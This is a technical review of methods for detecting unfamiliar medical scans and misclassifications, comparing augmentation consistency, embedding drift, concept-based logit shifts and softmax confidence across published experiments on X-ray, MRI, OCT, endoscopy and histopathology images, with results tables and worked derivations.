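The network learned to match views on ImageNet, so it should match views of unfamiliar images less well, which lowers m_in. Unfamiliar images should also lie further from the held-out ones, which lowers m_out. CADet multiplies m_out by a weight γ so that neither term dominates. On a further 2,000 ImageNet images, the variance was about 0.00008 for m_in and 0.0017 for m_out. Setting γ to the square root of the ratio of these variances, about 0.22, makes both terms vary equally.

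The same 2,000 images turn the score into a p-value:

p = (number of images with a lower score + 1) / 2,001

If 19 of them score lower than the new image, p is 20/2,001, or about 0.01. Flagging every image with a p-value of 0.05 or less is the same as using Kalita and Singh's threshold rule with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

Guille-Escuret and colleagues tested two collections of unseen classes: plants from iNaturalist, and ImageNet-O, which its creators designed to be difficult for ImageNet detectors. They also altered ImageNet images with three standard adversarial attacks, known as PGD, CW and FGSM. For comparison, they applied the same score to the embeddings of a supervised network, one trained with labels. The AUROCs were:

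| Images to detect | Contrastive network | Supervised network |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| PGD attack | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| CW attack | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| FGSM attack | 0.98 | 0.83 |

On unseen classes, CADet averaged 0.83 with both networks, but the networks had opposite strengths. Guille-Escuret and colleagues suspect that the contrastive network did worse on plants because it relies heavily on backgrounds, and the plants' backgrounds resemble those in ImageNet. The best competing method averaged 0.85 and MSP averaged 0.72. On adversarial inputs, CADet averaged 0.96, higher than competing methods tuned on examples of the attacks. A harder test would be an attacker who knew about the detector and tried to keep the embeddings stable too.

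Disagreement between views contributed little to CADet's performance on the unseen classes in ImageNet-O. Agreement between views, m_in, averaged 0.972 for ordinary ImageNet images, with a standard deviation of about 0.009. It averaged 0.969 for ImageNet-O, only a third of a standard deviation lower, and 0.954 for the PGD images, two standard deviations lower. The pattern was reversed for m_out, which measures similarity to familiar images. ImageNet-O was 1.1 standard deviations below ordinary images on this term, and PGD was less than 0.4 below. CADet therefore recognised ImageNet-O mainly by its distance from familiar images rather than by inconsistency between views.

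All these results are from 2022 and from natural images. Guille-Escuret and colleagues considered a ResNet-50's performance insufficient for real-world use.

### When the network ignores the alteration everywhere

CADet relies on crops and flips changing a network's embeddings more when the image is unfamiliar. But a network that has learned to give rotated copies of a chest film similar embeddings may do the same for a knee film, even if it was never trained on knee films.

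Some small experiments support CADet's assumption. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) trained networks on rotated 28 × 28 pixel images of either handwritten digits or clothing. Each network's outputs varied less under rotation on the kind of image it had trained on than on the other kind. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) similarly found, using shifted CIFAR-10 photographs, that augmentation mainly made networks stable on images prepared in the same way as the training images.

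Other experiments found that stability carries over to new classes. In *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training* (2021), networks trained on as few as 50 computer-generated objects from ten classes learned to ignore most alterations to objects from other classes. *Robustness to Transformations Across Categories* (2020) found that this transfer grew with the number of categories whose images were altered during training. If that holds for scans, this check would be least suitable for large networks trained on varied data, which are the ones hospitals are likely to use.

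*Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) later tested CADet on two existing ImageNet classifiers, using only m_in and five views per image. On photographs of new classes, the AUROC was 0.67 for a ResNet-50 and 0.21 for a vision transformer, a newer type of network. With the transformer, views of an unfamiliar image usually agreed more than views of a familiar one, while MSP reached an AUROC of 0.91. m_in did better on severe blur, noise, snow and brightness changes, with 0.80 for the transformer and 0.87 for the ResNet-50, but MSP was about as good on these.

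Outputs can also agree because the network barely responds to the image, even if it has not learned to handle the augmentation. Kvinge and colleagues found that networks with random, untrained weights gave more stable probabilities under rotation than trained ones, apparently because of this insensitivity. They suspect that trained networks may sometimes be stable on very unfamiliar images for the same reason. An OOD scan might therefore pass the check even when the network has extracted almost no information from it.

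These experiments used photographs, digits and synthetic objects, so they can only suggest what happens with medical images. An unseen lung disease on an otherwise ordinary chest film seems the hardest case to detect, because the network has learned to be invariant to small rotations on nearly identical films. It is harder to predict whether the method would detect a knee film.

The check needs an augmentation that the network ignores on familiar scans but not on others, and there may be none for a given network. Switching to an augmentation that the network never learned to ignore may not help, because the representations of familiar scans will drift too. *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) found that networks become stable mainly under the augmentations used in training, with some spillover to others. Training on rotations, for example, also made networks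 more stable under flips. Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) took a different approach in *CSI*, training the network to tell some strongly altered copies of an image apart from the original.

### Failure at a second task: cardiac MRI

Medical tests of contrastive networks do not always measure agreement between views. In *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging*, Bundele, Sarıtaş and colleagues (2025) compared eight self-supervised training methods on eleven medical datasets, but used the Mahalanobis distance as their OOD score.

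*Self-supervised Out-of-distribution Detection for Cardiac CMR Segmentation* (Gonzalez and Mukhopadhyay, 2021) describes networks that outline the blood pool of the heart's left ventricle on MRI and also learn a second task whose correct answer comes from the image itself. Because no doctor has to supply that answer, the software can calculate the network's loss, or error, on the second task for every new scan. A large loss suggests an unfamiliar scan. The detector multiplies this loss by a weight and adds the average spread of the segmentation across several dropout passes or several trained networks.

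The main signal is therefore failure at an auxiliary task, and whether this involves agreement between views depends on the task. In one version, the network draws the edges in the image, and there are no views to compare. The other version is contrastive:

loss = cos(z, z_other) − cos(z, z_view)

Here z is the scan's embedding, z_view is the embedding of an altered copy, and z_other is the embedding of a scan from another patient in the same dataset. The loss rises if z and z_view differ. It also rises if the network gives two patients from the new scanner similar embeddings, even when each patient's scan and altered copy match perfectly, so a high loss alone does not show which of these happened.

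Gonzalez and Mukhopadhyay used scans from 75 patients imaged on Siemens machines, 75 on Philips and 45 on General Electric, all at different centres, and cropped the images to 256 × 256 pixels. They trained networks on one group at a time and treated the other two as OOD. Networks trained on the Philips scans had a mean Dice coefficient of 0.87 on held-out Philips scans but only 0.14 on the General Electric ones. The table gives the FPR95, which here is the percentage of OOD scans accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of the training scans.

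| Signal | Trained on Siemens | Trained on Philips | Trained on General Electric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 93% | 90% | 91% |
| Contrastive loss alone | 61% | 60% | 91% |
| Dropout spread alone | 85% | 72% | 23% |
| Contrastive loss and dropout | 60% | 58% | 19% |

The combination worked better than either part alone, but on the General Electric networks almost all of the benefit came from dropout. Using three separately trained networks instead of dropout lowered the combined figures to 49%, 17% and 5%. Results for the edge-drawing loss varied even more between networks. Used alone, it accepted 99% of OOD scans for the Philips networks and 53% for the General Electric ones.

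Training may have made the contrastive version worse at detecting images from other scanners. It made the network less sensitive to the changes in its altered copies, which included different intensities, added noise, blur, simulated patient motion and uneven brightness. Many of these changes resemble the differences between scanners that the detector was meant to detect. The study also used one OOD dataset to choose the detector's settings before testing on the other, so a hospital with no examples from another scanner could not reproduce the procedure exactly.

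### Moving the embedding instead of the image

If a network has learned to ignore changes to the image, another option is to change the embedding directly. *When Confidence Lacks Concepts* (Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called CAPS, which pushes a scan's embedding towards the features typical of its predicted class and measures how much that class's logit changes.

To find those features, they train a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Some of these directions correspond to patterns that a doctor can name, such as the opening at the stomach's exit. For each class, CAPS selects the 20 directions that are most active on average in the training images, adds them together and scales the result to length 1. This gives a concept direction, v. For a new scan with embedding h and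 predicted class c, the score is the logit shift:

Δℓ = ℓ_c(h + βv) − ℓ_c(h)

where β sets the strength of the push. CAPS flags the scan if the shift is above a threshold that passes 95% of held-out familiar scans.

Familiar scans respond less strongly than unfamiliar ones to features of their own class because the network rescales every embedding to a standard size before computing the logits. As a simplified example, suppose each embedding has two numbers, v is (1, 0), rescaling sets the length to 1, and the logit is the first number after rescaling. A familiar scan might have the embedding (4, 0), which already points along v. Adding v gives (5, 0), which still rescales to (1, 0), so the logit stays at 1. An unfamiliar scan that lands in the same class only because no other fits better might have the embedding (0, 4). Adding v gives (1, 4), which raises the logit from 0 to 0.24.

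If that embedding were (0, 1) instead, the logit would rise to 0.71. The shift therefore also depends on the size of the embedding, and some of what CAPS detects may just be weak activation. CAPS measures whether the embedding contains the features that normally accompany the diagnosis. Unlike test-time augmentation, it doesn't test whether the diagnosis would change if the scan were slightly different.

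Chhetri and colleagues tested CAPS on 224 × 224 pixel images, with some classes held out as OOD. For endoscopy, they trained the network on three healthy landmarks of the digestive tract and held out the other five classes in the collection. For optical coherence tomography (OCT), which images the retina in cross-section, they trained it on normal eyes and eyes with abnormal blood vessel growth, and held out diabetic swelling and drusen (fatty deposits). For histopathology, they held out two kinds of colorectal cancer tissue. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the FPR95, again as the percentage of OOD images accepted.

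| Images | CAPS | Mahalanobis distance | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy | 0.80, 55% | 0.84, 41% | 0.51, 97% |
| Retinal OCT | 0.94, 25% | 0.90, 28% | 0.52, 96% |
| Histopathology | 0.95, 23% | 0.94, 26% | 0.92, 32% |

CAPS scored best of thirteen methods on the retinal and histopathology images, though on histopathology its AUROC was less than one percentage point above the next best. It still accepted about a quarter of the OOD images in both datasets. On endoscopy, the Mahalanobis distance was clearly better, and CAPS's results varied noticeably with the number of concepts and the strength of the push. Chhetri and colleagues attribute this to the small training set of 2,400 endoscopy images, compared with more than 60,000 for each of the other two image types. They had already pretrained the autoencoder on a much larger endoscopy collection to compensate, so a hospital with a few thousand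 images might not do any better.

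## When does disagreement say more than the model's own confidence?

Measuring drift or disagreement takes extra passes through the network, while MSP and the logit margin come from the same pass as the diagnosis. The extra passes are worth running only if they provide information that those two scores don't. Kalita and Singh studied this in their October 2026 preprint, with a short proof and many experiments, mostly on photographs. Disagreement added almost nothing for catching wrong answers on ordinary images, but it helped in a few situations where something had distorted the confidence itself.

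### How far the logits must move

The chest film from the first section has logits of 2.0 for pneumonia, 0.5 for effusion and −1.0 for normal, so its margin is 1.5. An augmented view of the film produces slightly different logits. The changes, one per class, form the logit displacement Δ, and its length ‖Δ‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares.

Let γ be the margin, a the class that the model predicts for the original image, and b a class that overtakes it on the view. On the original, a leads b by at least γ. The logit of b must therefore gain at least γ on the logit of a:

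γ ≤ Δ_b − Δ_a

For a displacement of a given length, this gain is largest if a's logit falls, b's rises by the same amount and no other logit changes. Each of the two then moves by ‖Δ‖/√2, which makes the gain √2‖Δ‖. So if the label changes,

γ ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖

With a margin of 2.0 and a displacement of 1.0, the runner-up can rise by at most 0.71 while the leader falls by 0.71. That narrows the gap by 1.41, to 0.59, so the label cannot change. The inequality holds for any classifier and any alteration. However, a large displacement does not always change the label. Adding 3 to all three logits of the chest film produces a displacement of 5.2 but leaves every probability the same.

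### When the extra passes are redundant

Whether augmentation changes a predicted label depends on the original logits and how augmentation shifts them. The first pass already gives the logits, so only the shift is new information. Kalita and Singh show that the shift helps detect errors only if it tends to differ between correctly and incorrectly classified images with the same original logits.

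Suppose a model gives two films the same logits, 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and so labels both as pneumonia. One patient does have pneumonia, but the other has an effusion, so the second label is wrong. If faint noise typically moves both sets of logits in the same way, the two labels are equally likely to change, and a change is no evidence of an error. If noise tends to move the misread film's logits further, a change is a useful warning.

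In the first case, the probability that a prediction is correct stays the same after one learns its label stability and confidence deviation:

P(correct | logits, LS, CD) = P(correct | logits)

No score that uses all of this information can then have a higher AUROC than the best score based on the logits alone. MSP may not be that best score, so another method may still beat it.

The proof works for any yes-or-no property of an image, including whether it is OOD. For disagreement to add information beyond the model's confidence, the views of a knee film must therefore disagree more than those of a chest film with the same logits. This is stricter than the usual condition for consistency checks, which only requires the knee film's views to disagree more than a chest film's. That difference could arise because the knee film has a smaller margin, which a single pass would have shown.

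### The test on unaltered images

Kalita and Singh ran 201 evaluations, with three random seeds for each combination of model and dataset. Three of the datasets contain photographs: CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 pixels), STL-10 (96 × 96) and Intel-Scene (150 × 150). The only medical dataset, OCTMNIST, contains retinal OCT scans at 28 × 28 pixels. Each evaluation used 1,000 images and the six mild augmentations described earlier.

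Many of the networks were "frozen", meaning they kept the features learned from ImageNet and only their last layer was trained on the new images. The AUROCs below measure how well each score separated correct from incorrect predictions on unaltered images.

| Models | Evaluations | MSP | Consistency score | Label stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
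| Frozen vision transformers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Thirteen mixed architectures | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Ensembles of five last layers | 36 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.678 |

MSP did better in every group. For the frozen convolutional networks, the consistency score was 0.057 lower (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073). The gap was largest on the retinal scans, where MSP reached 0.778 and the consistency score reached 0.693. Changing the relative weights of label stability and confidence deviation made almost no difference. Three other definitions of confidence deviation were also tried, and none brought the score within 0.04 of MSP.

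The result fits earlier work on failure detection. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt et al., 2022) compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets and found that none of the advanced methods consistently beat plain softmax confidence. Softmax confidence was also the best method overall in the large comparison in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2023).

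A consistency check might still be useful if it caught the confident mistakes that MSP misses. Scan B in the earlier example could be one. Kalita and Singh tested this on predictions with an MSP of at least 0.90, about 600 images per evaluation, of which 15 were wrong. Label stability scored 0.508 at separating these errors from correct predictions, which is about chance. The consistency score reached 0.692, but the logit margin did better, at 0.773.

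They also tested the redundancy condition more directly. They sorted each frozen model's images into ten groups by margin and checked within each group whether wrong predictions had larger displacements than correct ones. The average AUROC was 0.515, with only 37 of the 84 evaluations above 0.5. Label stability did slightly better, at 0.535. Adding both measures to a statistical model that already used the margin raised its AUROC by 0.003. Evidently, the augmentations moved correctly and incorrectly classified images about equally far, and the labels that changed were mostly those with small margins.

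This test supports the result more strongly for uncertain predictions than for confident ones, where errors are most dangerous. It counted a group only if at least five of its predictions were wrong, and the groups with the largest margins probably often had fewer. For confident predictions, the evidence is mainly the comparison above, which had only about 15 errors per evaluation.

### Averaging the views

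Kalita and Singh did beat MSP with one use of the extra passes. On the networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, they averaged the predictions over flipped and slightly shifted copies of each image and used the confidence of the average as the score. Its AUROC was 0.939, compared with 0.920 for MSP and 0.904 for the consistency score. This result contradicted their advance prediction that no consistency-type score would beat MSP on unaltered images.

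The three example scans show why averaging can work better. MSP accepted scan B, and disagreement accepted scan C. The average probability of pneumonia is 62.5% for both and 90% for the dependable scan A, so an 80% threshold would flag only B and C. Averaging retains the information that a prediction is weak, which a pure measure of disagreement discards.

Across the thirteen mixed architectures, however, averaging only tied with MSP at 0.865, although it still did far better than counting how often the views agreed on a label (0.742). Averaging also relies on the network's mean prediction over the views staying close to its prediction for the original image. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026) reports that this assumption fails systematically on 28 × 28 pixel images of colorectal tissue, skin lesions and blood cells, and that averaging can make medical classifiers worse. A developer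 should therefore check the assumption on the hospital's own scans first.

### Noise is an exception

The redundancy condition should fail if something corrupts the logits themselves. Kalita and Singh looked for such cases in CIFAR-10-C, a public set of CIFAR-10 photographs with 19 kinds of damage at five levels of severity. Over the whole set, the consistency score was 0.828, again slightly below MSP's 0.835. But on the four kinds of noise, it beat the logit margin by 0.05 to 0.11.

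Noise had made the networks badly overconfident, with average confidence 38 percentage points above accuracy. Blur was the most useful augmentation. Used alone, it detected errors on the noisy images with an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction based on the noise is likely to change, while one based on the object is likely to stay the same. Two images with identical logits can therefore respond differently to blur, which violates the redundancy condition.

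It is harder to use this without knowing what has gone wrong with an image. Kalita and Singh's combined detector added label stability and confidence deviation to the usual confidence scores, and it needed labelled examples to learn how much weight to give each of them. Its gain on noisy images depended on which examples it had seen:

| Training examples for the combined detector | Gain in AUROC on noisy images |
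|---|---|
| The same kind of noise | 0.13 |
| Other damage, including other kinds of noise | 0.067 |
| Unaltered images only | 0.009 |
| Every kind of damage except noise | 0.002 |

When the detector was instead tested on blurred photographs without having trained on any, the added measures lowered its AUROC by 0.046. Using the consistency score alone avoids the training step, but on blurred images it did about 0.04 worse than the margin. The check therefore seems best suited to a known problem, such as a scanner protocol that produces noisy images, and is a poor general precaution against unknown shifts.

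### Unfamiliar images

Kalita and Singh tested OOD detection on the fourteen networks trained fully on CIFAR-10, using two other datasets of 32 × 32 pixel images. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, which look nothing like the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 is the harder test because it contains ordinary photographs of other kinds of object. One of the competing scores, energy, is based on the logarithm of the sum in the softmax formula's denominator, so it keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax removes.

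| Score | AUROC on SVHN | AUROC on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.890 | 0.853 |
| Energy | 0.889 | 0.853 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.889 | 0.801 |
| Consistency score, all six augmentations | 0.841 | 0.844 |
| Consistency score, noise only | 0.910 | 0.846 |
| Embedding drift | 0.768 | 0.811 |
| Label stability | 0.684 | 0.725 |

Kalita and Singh predicted before the experiment that consistency would not beat energy or the Mahalanobis distance on SVHN, or MSP on CIFAR-100, and both predictions held. Consistency trailed MSP by only 0.009 on CIFAR-100. Label stability was the weakest score on both datasets, and embedding drift was also weak.

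The score based on noise alone beat MSP on SVHN in 39 of 42 evaluations, which shows that the choice of augmentation can change whether the method outperforms MSP. But nobody had predicted this result, the advantage was only 0.02, and it disappeared on CIFAR-100, so the result needs confirmation on other data before anyone relies on it.

Consistency also did poorly at detecting damaged images. With a threshold chosen on some kinds of damage and tested on others, the consistency score had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two groups) of 0.72, compared with 0.94 for MSP. All of these tests used small photographs, and an unseen disease on a chest film may be harder to detect than a new kind of object in CIFAR-100.

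### Stable but wrong

A model's labels can be stable even when many are wrong, as the results on retinal scans show. OCTMNIST has four classes: abnormal blood vessel growth, diabetic swelling, drusen and normal. A frozen ResNet-18 classified only 63% of the test scans correctly but had a label stability of 91%. The other frozen networks had accuracies of 57% to 66% and label stabilities of 91% to 94%. The stability figures are slightly inflated because one of the six augmentations, the two-degree rotation, left images of this size unchanged.

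One explanation is that features learned from everyday photographs do not suit retinal images. Kalita and Singh tested this by training a ResNet-18 on OCTMNIST from scratch. Its accuracy rose to 75%, but its label stability was 95%, so many of its errors were still stable. When they stopped training once it was about as accurate as the frozen network, the two networks had about the same gap between accuracy and consistency.

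The difference in class frequencies between the training and test sets explains more. In the training data, 47% of the scans were normal and 8% showed drusen, while the test set contained equal numbers of all four classes. The frozen ResNet-18 recognised 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong answers on them were as stable under augmentation as its other predictions. The network had learned a bias against predicting drusen, and rotating or brightening a scan does not change that bias.

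A developer who knows the class frequencies in both settings can correct for the difference by adding to each logit the logarithm of the class's new frequency divided by its old one. This adds ln(0.25/0.080), or 1.14, to the drusen logit and ln(0.25/0.472), or −0.64, to the normal logit. A scan that the network had classified as normal by a margin of less than 1.78 over drusen is now classified as drusen or another class. Across all the convolutional networks tested on OCTMNIST, frozen or not, the correction raised the share of drusen scans recognised from 14% to 53% and closed about 40% of the gap between accuracy and consistency. It worked less well when software had to estimate the new frequencies from unlabelled scans.

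Kalita and Singh then produced the same problem deliberately. They removed 98% of the bird and cat images from the CIFAR-10 training data and retrained the last layer of a frozen ResNet-18. The model recognised only 9% of the birds and cats in the test set, but its label stability on them was 82%. This makes class frequency a convincing cause of stable errors, although the rest of the retinal gap remains unexplained. A hospital could meet the same problem after moving a classifier from a screening programme, where most people are healthy, to a specialist clinic. A consistency check could miss the classifier's errors there even if every scan came from a familiar scanner and showed a disease the classifier was trained to recognise.

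A network's output can also be consistent because its confidence is low on everything, as with scan C. In another experiment, Kalita and Singh trained a last layer for only 50 steps. It was right 79% of the time on a ten-class task, but its top probability averaged 26%. Its consistency score was 0.945, close to the fully trained version's 0.955.

### A guarantee of stability

A developer can also use the flip inequality to certify, without augmenting a new scan, that the augmentations would not change its label. They first augment held-out scans and record √2 times the largest displacement for each. They then use the threshold rule from the second section to choose a threshold that few of these numbers exceed, and certify any new scan whose logit margin is above it.

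With the tolerated rate set at 5%, at most 5% of all scans from the same source will both receive a certificate and change label under an augmentation. In each of Kalita and Singh's 84 evaluations, this happened to at most 0.3% of the images. On average, 23% of images received a certificate, but the share ranged from 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for transformers on STL-10.

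The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the 5% refers to all scans, not just certified ones. If only 1.2% of images receive a certificate, at most 1.2% can both receive one and change label, so the guarantee would hold even if every certified label changed. The observed rates are much more reassuring than the guarantee. As with any threshold from this rule, both the guarantee and the observed rates may fail to hold after a change of scanner.

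A certificate also does not show that the diagnosis is correct. The network classified 98.9% of certified images correctly, compared with 82.6% of the others, because the certificate selects images with large margins, which usually go with correct answers. But if the network classified a retinal scan with drusen as normal by a wide margin, that scan would also receive a certificate. The guarantee would still hold, because the augmentations would not change the wrong label.

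### Do these results apply to larger scans?

The flip inequality applies to images of any size, but whether disagreement is redundant depends on the network and the images. The OCTMNIST experiments cannot show whether it is redundant for hospital scans, because a 28 × 28 pixel retinal scan has lost most of the fine detail that doctors use.

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, give a closer comparison, using chest X-rays at 320 × 320 pixels. They trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on films from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested both on other NIH films and on films from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network scores every finding separately, so the margin here is the distance between a finding's logit and the threshold for reporting it. To measure disagreement,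 they compared each film with its mirror image. The AUROCs measure how well each score separated correct from false reports of a finding.

| Network and test films | Margin | Agreement with mirror image | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 0.646 | 0.549 | 0.646 |
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.616 | 0.625 |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.489 | 0.669 |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.660 | 0.579 | 0.661 |
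| Transformer, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.612 | 0.664 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.550 | 0.676 |

The pattern resembles the one on small images. The margin was better in five of the six comparisons, and in the sixth the difference was only 0.009, on 480 reports. Adding agreement helped slightly at Stanford but made results slightly worse in Hanoi. For missed findings, adding agreement raised the AUROC by at most 0.003.

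The test was not very favourable to disagreement, though. A single mirrored view gives little to compare, and the networks had trained on mirrored films, so they had probably learned to ignore the change. Chapagai and colleagues also computed the margin from the average prediction for the film and its mirror image, so the margin used the second view too. The table therefore compares averaging two views with measuring how much they differ.

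Results are more hopeful with larger rotations and a comparison of embeddings. In *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring*, Shu, Chiu and colleagues (2025) rotated 42,918 test films from the MIMIC-CXR collection by 15 and 30 degrees in each direction. They divided the films into four groups by how far the embeddings moved in total in RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays without diagnoses. Across three classifiers and four conditions, recall (the share of diseased films that the classifier caught) was generally 0.2 to 0.3 lower in the group whose embeddings moved the most than in the more stable groups. The difference remained when the groups were matched for how common the disease was. The least stable group also had the highest average confidence.

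Shu and colleagues' results do not establish their conclusion that instability exposes errors that confidence hides. The high confidence came mostly from films without the disease. Among diseased films, average confidence was similar in all four groups, and that average combines caught and missed cases. Classifiers also ranked diseased films above healthy ones more reliably in the unstable group than in the others, so a lower threshold for that group might catch many of the missed cases. To show that instability adds information, they would have had to compare films with the same predicted probability, as Kalita and Singh did with the margin.

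The evidence for using disagreement between separately trained networks is stronger on full scans. *IMPACT-Seg* (2026) tested ways to detect badly segmented structures on CT and MRI, defined as those with a Dice coefficient below 0.7. In four comparisons on external data, disagreement between networks trained on different parts of the training data detected these failures with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.94, compared with 0.61 to 0.85 for low confidence and 0.77 to 0.85 for simply treating small structures as risky.

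The redundancy condition helps explain the contrast. A second network has learned different features, so its output can reveal an error that can't be detected from the first network's logits. Five last layers trained on the same features are much less independent, and in Kalita and Singh's experiments, an ensemble of them raised the AUROC of MSP only from 0.851 to 0.854. Augmented views share even more, because the same network processes all of them.

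## Which augmentations are clinically meaningful, and how strong should they be?

An augmentation helps detect OOD scans only if it preserves the correct reading of the scan and affects predictions for familiar and unfamiliar scans differently. If it alters the correct reading, a changed prediction may be right. Weak augmentations rarely alter the correct reading but may not change any predictions, while strong ones change the predictions for almost every scan, familiar or not.

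The simplest possible check shows why both extremes fail. Suppose that a developer uses a single augmentation and flags a scan if its label changes. If this happens to a share p of familiar scans and a share q of unfamiliar ones, then

AUROC = 1/2 + (q − p)/2

A one-degree rotation might change the model's label for 1% of chest films and 2% of knee films, which gives an AUROC of 0.505. A five-degree rotation might change 4% and 30%, for an AUROC of 0.63. At 45 degrees, the figures might be 60% and 65%, and the AUROC falls to 0.525. The formula is more complicated with several views or with probabilities, but the score still separates the two groups only if they respond differently. Kalita and Singh showed that the score can improve on the model's own confidence only if the groups respond differently even when their original logits are the same.

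### Rotating, cropping and mirroring

Small rotations and shifts suit most scans because patients' positions vary slightly. Training settings suggest the usual range. *Automated Cardiothoracic Ratio Calculation and Cardiomegaly Detection using Deep Learning Approach* (2020) uses rotations of up to eight degrees for chest X-rays. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) describes a "light" set of augmentations for 224 × 224 pixel images, in which about two-thirds of the rotations are smaller than five degrees and shifts reach 32 pixels along each axis.

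Larger rotations are valid if the anatomy has no fixed orientation, as with the fetal heads that Wang and colleagues rotated through every angle, but not if the model's task is to predict orientation. *Prediction of Geometric Transformation on Cardiac MRI via Convolutional Neural Network* (2022) describes a network that recognises how a heart scan is oriented. A flip or a quarter turn would change the network's correct output, but a rotation of about ten degrees only imitates a slightly crooked scan.

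Shifts and crops can remove the part of an image that shows the disease. Shifting a 224-pixel-wide chest X-ray by 32 pixels, a seventh of its width, can push the outer edge of a lung, where a small pneumothorax may show, out of the picture. Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020), in *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*, found a similar problem in photographs of flowers. Cropping helped a network recognise roses, because almost any part of a rose shows its petal texture, but hurt with bougainvilleas, because many crops missed the white stamen that identifies them. On ImageNet, averaging predictions over flips, crops and zooms improved a ResNet-18 overall, but a little over a third of the labels it changed were wrong afterwards. Shanmugam and colleagues advise using smaller alterations when the classes look alike, as they often do in diagnosis.

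Mirroring suits microscope images of tissue, because the tissue has no left or right side that matters to the diagnosis and the laboratory could have placed it on the slide in any orientation. A mirrored chest X-ray, however, shows the heart on the wrong side, as in dextrocardia, a rare condition in which the heart points to the right. A classifier that reports dextrocardia should therefore change its answer, while a pneumonia classifier should not, because the pneumonia is still there. But hospitals almost never produce such a film, so it may be out of distribution for a network that has not trained on mirrored images.

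Developers differ on whether to mirror images. The 2020 study of heart size mirrored its lung images but not its heart images. *COVID-19 Classification of X-ray Images Using Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes training with mirrored chest films, and notes that the direction in which the X-ray was taken was not always labelled. When measuring uncertainty, Bisbal and colleagues used only rotations and shifts, in the same ranges as in training. Their network gives left and right brain arteries separate labels, so mirroring would have swapped the correct labels. *FleXray* (2026) describes stamping an "L" or "R" at a random place on training X-rays, which is harmless when a network only outlines bones but could mislead one that reports which side is injured.

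Eyes are an intermediate case because the left and right retinas are near mirror images. Mirroring an image of a left eye makes it look much like a right eye, which most retinal networks have had in their training data. *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023) describes flipping every right-eye image before training so that all the images looked like left eyes. A mirrored image would be unlike that network's training data, even though the anatomy is plausible.

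### Noise and brightness in CT and MRI

CT intensities have a fixed physical meaning. On the Hounsfield scale, air is −1,000 and water is 0, while brain tissue measures roughly 35 and fresh blood roughly 60. Adding 25 units to a head scan therefore makes healthy brain look like a bleed. MRI intensities have no fixed scale, so a small overall change in an MRI scan's brightness is usually harmless.

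Noise is a more natural alteration for CT because it varies with the radiation dose. As a rule of thumb, noise grows with the inverse square root of the dose, so halving the dose raises it by about 41%. Adding independent noise to each pixel is only a crude imitation of low-dose noise, because reconstructing a CT image turns noise in the measurements into grain and streaks. Realism alone is not enough, since even realistic low-dose noise may hide a faint bleed.

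Developers can simulate two common MRI artifacts. When a patient moves during the scan, the image has blurred edges and faint ghost copies of the anatomy. The receiver coil can make one side of the image brighter than the other, in a smooth gradient called a bias field. Mild versions don't change the diagnosis, but a ghost that crosses a lesion, or a gradient steep enough to look like abnormal tissue, may change it.

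### Stain and lighting

Pathology laboratories usually stain tissue with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. The strength of each dye varies between hospitals, so making one slightly stronger or weaker is realistic, but shifting every colour until the pink turns blue is unrealistic. Some slides use a brown stain to mark a protein, and pathologists grade these by how dark the brown is, so even a modest colour change may alter the correct grade.

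In endoscopy, the lamp is at the tip of the instrument, so nearby tissue is bright, distant tissue is dark and wet surfaces reflect white spots. Changing the exposure or rotating the image imitates ordinary movement of the instrument. Making the tissue redder can change the clinical meaning of the image, because redness can be a sign of inflammation.

*An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) describes software that uses language models to choose realistic alterations for a given clinic. In a test on a leading melanoma classifier from a 2020 competition, modest changes in brightness reduced the share of melanomas it caught from 59% to 47%. The alteration was valid because it didn't change the diagnosis, but it disturbed the classifier even on familiar images.

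Their example for dermatoscopes, which take magnified pictures of skin, also shows why a clinician should check the ranges. A discussion between two language models produced ranges of 70% to 130% for brightness and 85 to 95 for JPEG quality, with hue shifts of up to 0.15. If the hue figure is a fraction of the colour wheel, as in much image software, the largest shift is 54 degrees, enough to make red skin look yellow. Dermatologists use colour to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles, so they would probably reject a shift that large.

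### A reviewed set of CT augmentations

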